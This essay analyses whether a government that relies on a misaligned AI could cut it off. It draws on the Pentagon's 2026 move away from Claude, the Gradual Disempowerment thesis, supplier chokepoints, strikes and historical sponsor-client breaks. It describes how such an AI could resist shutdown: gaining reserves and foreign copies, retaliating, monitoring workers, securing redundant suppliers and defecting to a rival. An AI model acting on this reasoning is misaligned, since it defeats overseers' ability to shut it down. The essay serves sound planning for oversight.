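The best evidence on how long a government needs to stop relying on an AI comes from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model the American military approved for its classified networks. Staff used AI tools to analyse intelligence, plan operations and help target weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to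 stop using the company's products.

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a memo ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The memo allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative". In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

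Many of the people who used Claude did not want to lose it. Military Times reported that some were stalling and others were preparing to return to it after the dispute. Some staff had gone back to searching through data by hand in Excel. One contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The order also covered the Pentagon's suppliers, and a contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* said most of them would struggle to show that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chains.

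Accounts of the change differ. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Michael said that work on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved months earlier. But in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC's sources said that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran a week before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped. By then, it was more than seven months since Hegseth's order and over a month past the Pentagon's own deadline.

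The Pentagon could presumably have blocked Claude much sooner, but doing so would have hurt its operations during a war. It also had better options than most sponsors would, because OpenAI, Google and xAI could provide other models and Anthropic fought the decision only in court. Even so, Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. A sponsor whose only advanced AI was the misaligned one would have no other model to move its work to.

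How much a country would lose by cutting the AI off depends on how much the AI does and how long it takes to replace. If the AI produced 5% of the country's output and replacing it took seven months, the country would lose about 3% of a year's output. If the AI produced 40% and replacing it took three years, the loss would be 1.2 years' output. These invented examples leave out knock-on effects, such as factories that sit idle because the AI had scheduled their deliveries. They also assume that the AI's work stops completely until the replacement is ready.

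A sponsor might have to choose between cutting the AI off suddenly, which would hurt the sponsor's own people, and withdrawing gradually, which would do less harm but give the AI warning. The Pentagon could publicly announce a six-month deadline because it did not expect Claude to do anything about it.

Private companies can also become dependent on an AI. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees in the House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The House report found that the full extent of such use was hard to track.

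House chairmen warned that removing Chinese open-weight models from US companies later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). This prediction comes from politicians who want to restrict the models, and nobody has yet tested it by removing them. Still, a sponsor that did not know where its companies were using an AI could not be sure that all use had stopped.

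### States that no longer need their people

A government also needs people who can cut the AI off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Soldiers and police can stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

AI could weaken these ties by producing most of the wealth and doing most of the policing and fighting. Better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, people could struggle to follow or challenge them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, governments and companies would adopt AI because those that didn't would fall behind, so no AI would have to plan any of this.

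The same process could leave a sponsor unable to act even if its leaders were worried. They might rely on the AI for advice about whether to switch it off, and officials might need other AI systems to check that advice. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to take over. A country could therefore run short of engineers and analysts to fall back on before the AI had fully replaced them.

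Armed force might not let the allies cut the AI off either. Shulman told Patel that people could still destroy an AI's servers until it had something that did not depend on them or had gained control of society. But he also described a government whose largely automated military does not obey when ordered to act. To keep the option of force, a sponsor would need human soldiers near the data centres, with weapons and communications that did not run on the AI.

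The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is theoretical, and its historical evidence comes from states without advanced AI. It also applies less to an AI that still needs thousands of workers, because the technicians who keep its power stations running can shut them down, even if the government has little need for anyone else. But an AI might take over intelligence analysis and military planning years before it could repair a turbine. A sponsor could then have the workers to cut the AI off but no independent way to judge whether it needed to.

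### Retaliation and rivals

Trying to cut the AI off and failing could be worse than not trying. Suppose leaders think there is a 30% chance that a cut-off would fail and provoke the AI into attacking them, and a 20% chance that it will attack them if they do nothing. If an attack would do the same harm in both cases, doing nothing looks safer.

Waiting could make a cut-off more likely to fail, because the AI could gain reserves, foreign copies and influence over the country's weapons. It would also need the sponsor less, so it would be more likely to turn on the sponsor even if no one tried to cut it off. By the time leaders thought waiting was more dangerous than acting, a cut-off might have little chance of working.

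If a rival was willing to take the AI in, the AI's software and its knowledge of the sponsor's defences could already be abroad by the time the sponsor cut off the electricity. The chips and robots would stay in the country, intact, and a later government could switch them back on. But the sponsor would have lost the AI's help, and its rival would have gained an adviser that knew where the sponsor's defences were weak.

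A sponsor could reduce these risks if, from the start, it kept some power stations, radars and military communications free of the AI's software and practised running essential services without it. These precautions would cost money, and an AI that noticed them might conclude that the sponsor was planning to end the alliance. The sponsor could insist on them more easily at the beginning, when the AI most needed a deal.

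### Must all the suppliers act together?

Suppliers have to act together only if the AI can replace any of them. Take an AI that gets its electricity, cooling water and repair crews from three different suppliers and has no other source for any of them. If each has an independent 30% chance of refusing in a given year, the chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

Any one refusal would be enough to stop the AI, though it would take longer if only the repair crews left. If all three suppliers offered electricity and any one could provide enough, the AI would lose its supply only if they all refused:

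0.3³ = 2.7%

An AI would therefore be much safer with several suppliers for each essential input, though the suppliers would not decide independently. One supplier's refusal might encourage others to refuse, or the AI's response to it might frighten them into continuing to supply it.

These numbers also affect who gets to decide on a cut-off. If a few officials or companies held the only chokepoint, only they could stop the AI, and they could refuse even if everyone else wanted it stopped.

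Workers could cut off something the AI needs by striking. A small power station, for example, might depend on only 20 operators, with five on each of four shifts. The government could probably replace one of them, but it would struggle to replace all 20 on the same day. The operators would only need to stay home at the same time, even if they disagreed about politics.

Organising the strike would be the hard part, because each worker would want to know that the others would join before taking the risk, and the AI might be watching. Workers who wore cameras and earpieces to get their instructions would be carrying the AI's microphones all day. One worker could cut the site's power alone by opening a breaker, but it would stay off only if other people stopped the AI's supporters from closing the breaker again.

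Divisions inside a government could lead to a cut-off or prevent one. In 1984, the United States Congress banned military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Officials in the Reagan administration kept the rebels supplied anyway, partly with money from secret arms sales to Iran. Likewise, one part of a sponsor's government might order a cut-off while another kept the AI running. The Pentagon staff who hoped to go back to Claude show how the people who use an AI can slow down an order to remove it, though unlike the Reagan officials, they were not defying the law.

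### Sponsors that withdrew their support

States have often armed rebels abroad and later abandoned them. In the early 1970s, Iran backed Kurdish rebels in Iraq. In March 1975, Iran ended its support in exchange for the border settlement it wanted from Iraq, and the revolt collapsed within weeks. The rebels relied heavily on Iran for weapons and a safe place to retreat to, and they could not quickly find another sponsor.

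The Soviet Union's break with China had a slower effect. In the summer of 1960, Moscow recalled the technical experts it had sent to help build Chinese industry, and they left within weeks. The recall was easy because the experts were Soviet citizens and the Soviet economy did not depend on China. It disrupted many Chinese projects, but China had already learned enough to continue some of the most important ones. In October 1964, China tested its first atomic bomb, which it had begun developing with Soviet help.

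An AI that had worked alongside human technicians for years could also keep much of what it had learned from them. But China had a huge population to do the work after the experts left. An AI without robots or other workers would have nobody to carry out physical repairs, such as fixing a pump, even if it knew how.

A client can also become strong enough to dismiss its sponsor. Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila overthrow the government of Zaire in 1997, and he became president of the renamed Democratic Republic of the Congo. In July 1998 he ordered Rwanda's troops to leave. Rwanda and Uganda then supported new rebellions against him, but they failed to remove him because he now had his own state and new allies in Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia, which sent soldiers to defend him.

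These cases are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often cut-offs succeed. Rebels are also more vulnerable than an AI to losing supplies, because they constantly need food and ammunition, whereas an AI with a good store of parts could go years without new ones. But they are less vulnerable in that they can scatter into the mountains, unlike a large data centre.

### Could the allies return to the rest of the world?

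A government that had sheltered a misaligned AI might have no other allies if it switched the AI off. It would lose the AI's protection while other countries still had sanctions and arrest warrants in place and were perhaps planning an attack. Its leaders might keep the AI running even after they stopped trusting it, because they trusted their enemies even less.

Outsiders could offer an amnesty, but they too would struggle to make a credible promise, because they would have less reason to keep it once the AI was gone. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons, so its leaders would be particularly hard to persuade.

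An amnesty for workers might be easier to believe. Other countries would gain little by prosecuting thousands of technicians, and could offer them jobs and homes abroad before anyone switched off the AI. Repair crews and power station operators could then leave even if their leaders stayed loyal to the AI. The sponsor might close its borders to stop them, but could not easily make skilled people work well against their will.

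Outsiders could also offer technology to replace what the AI did. The Pentagon's experience suggests that this would help most if the replacement was ready before the cut-off. But a sponsor that relied on a foreign company's AI could itself be cut off. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that allied governments were already using Mythos 5 to find security flaws in critical systems when the American government restricted it. They lost access along with everyone else. A state that had just betrayed one powerful partner might not want to depend on another that could withdraw its help in an evening.

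The sponsor could avoid this problem by downloading a model and running it itself. That model would probably be less capable than the AI it replaced, and the sponsor would need enough working chips to run it. The sponsor could reuse the chips in the data centres it had just switched off, if its engineers could be sure that nothing of the old AI remained on them.
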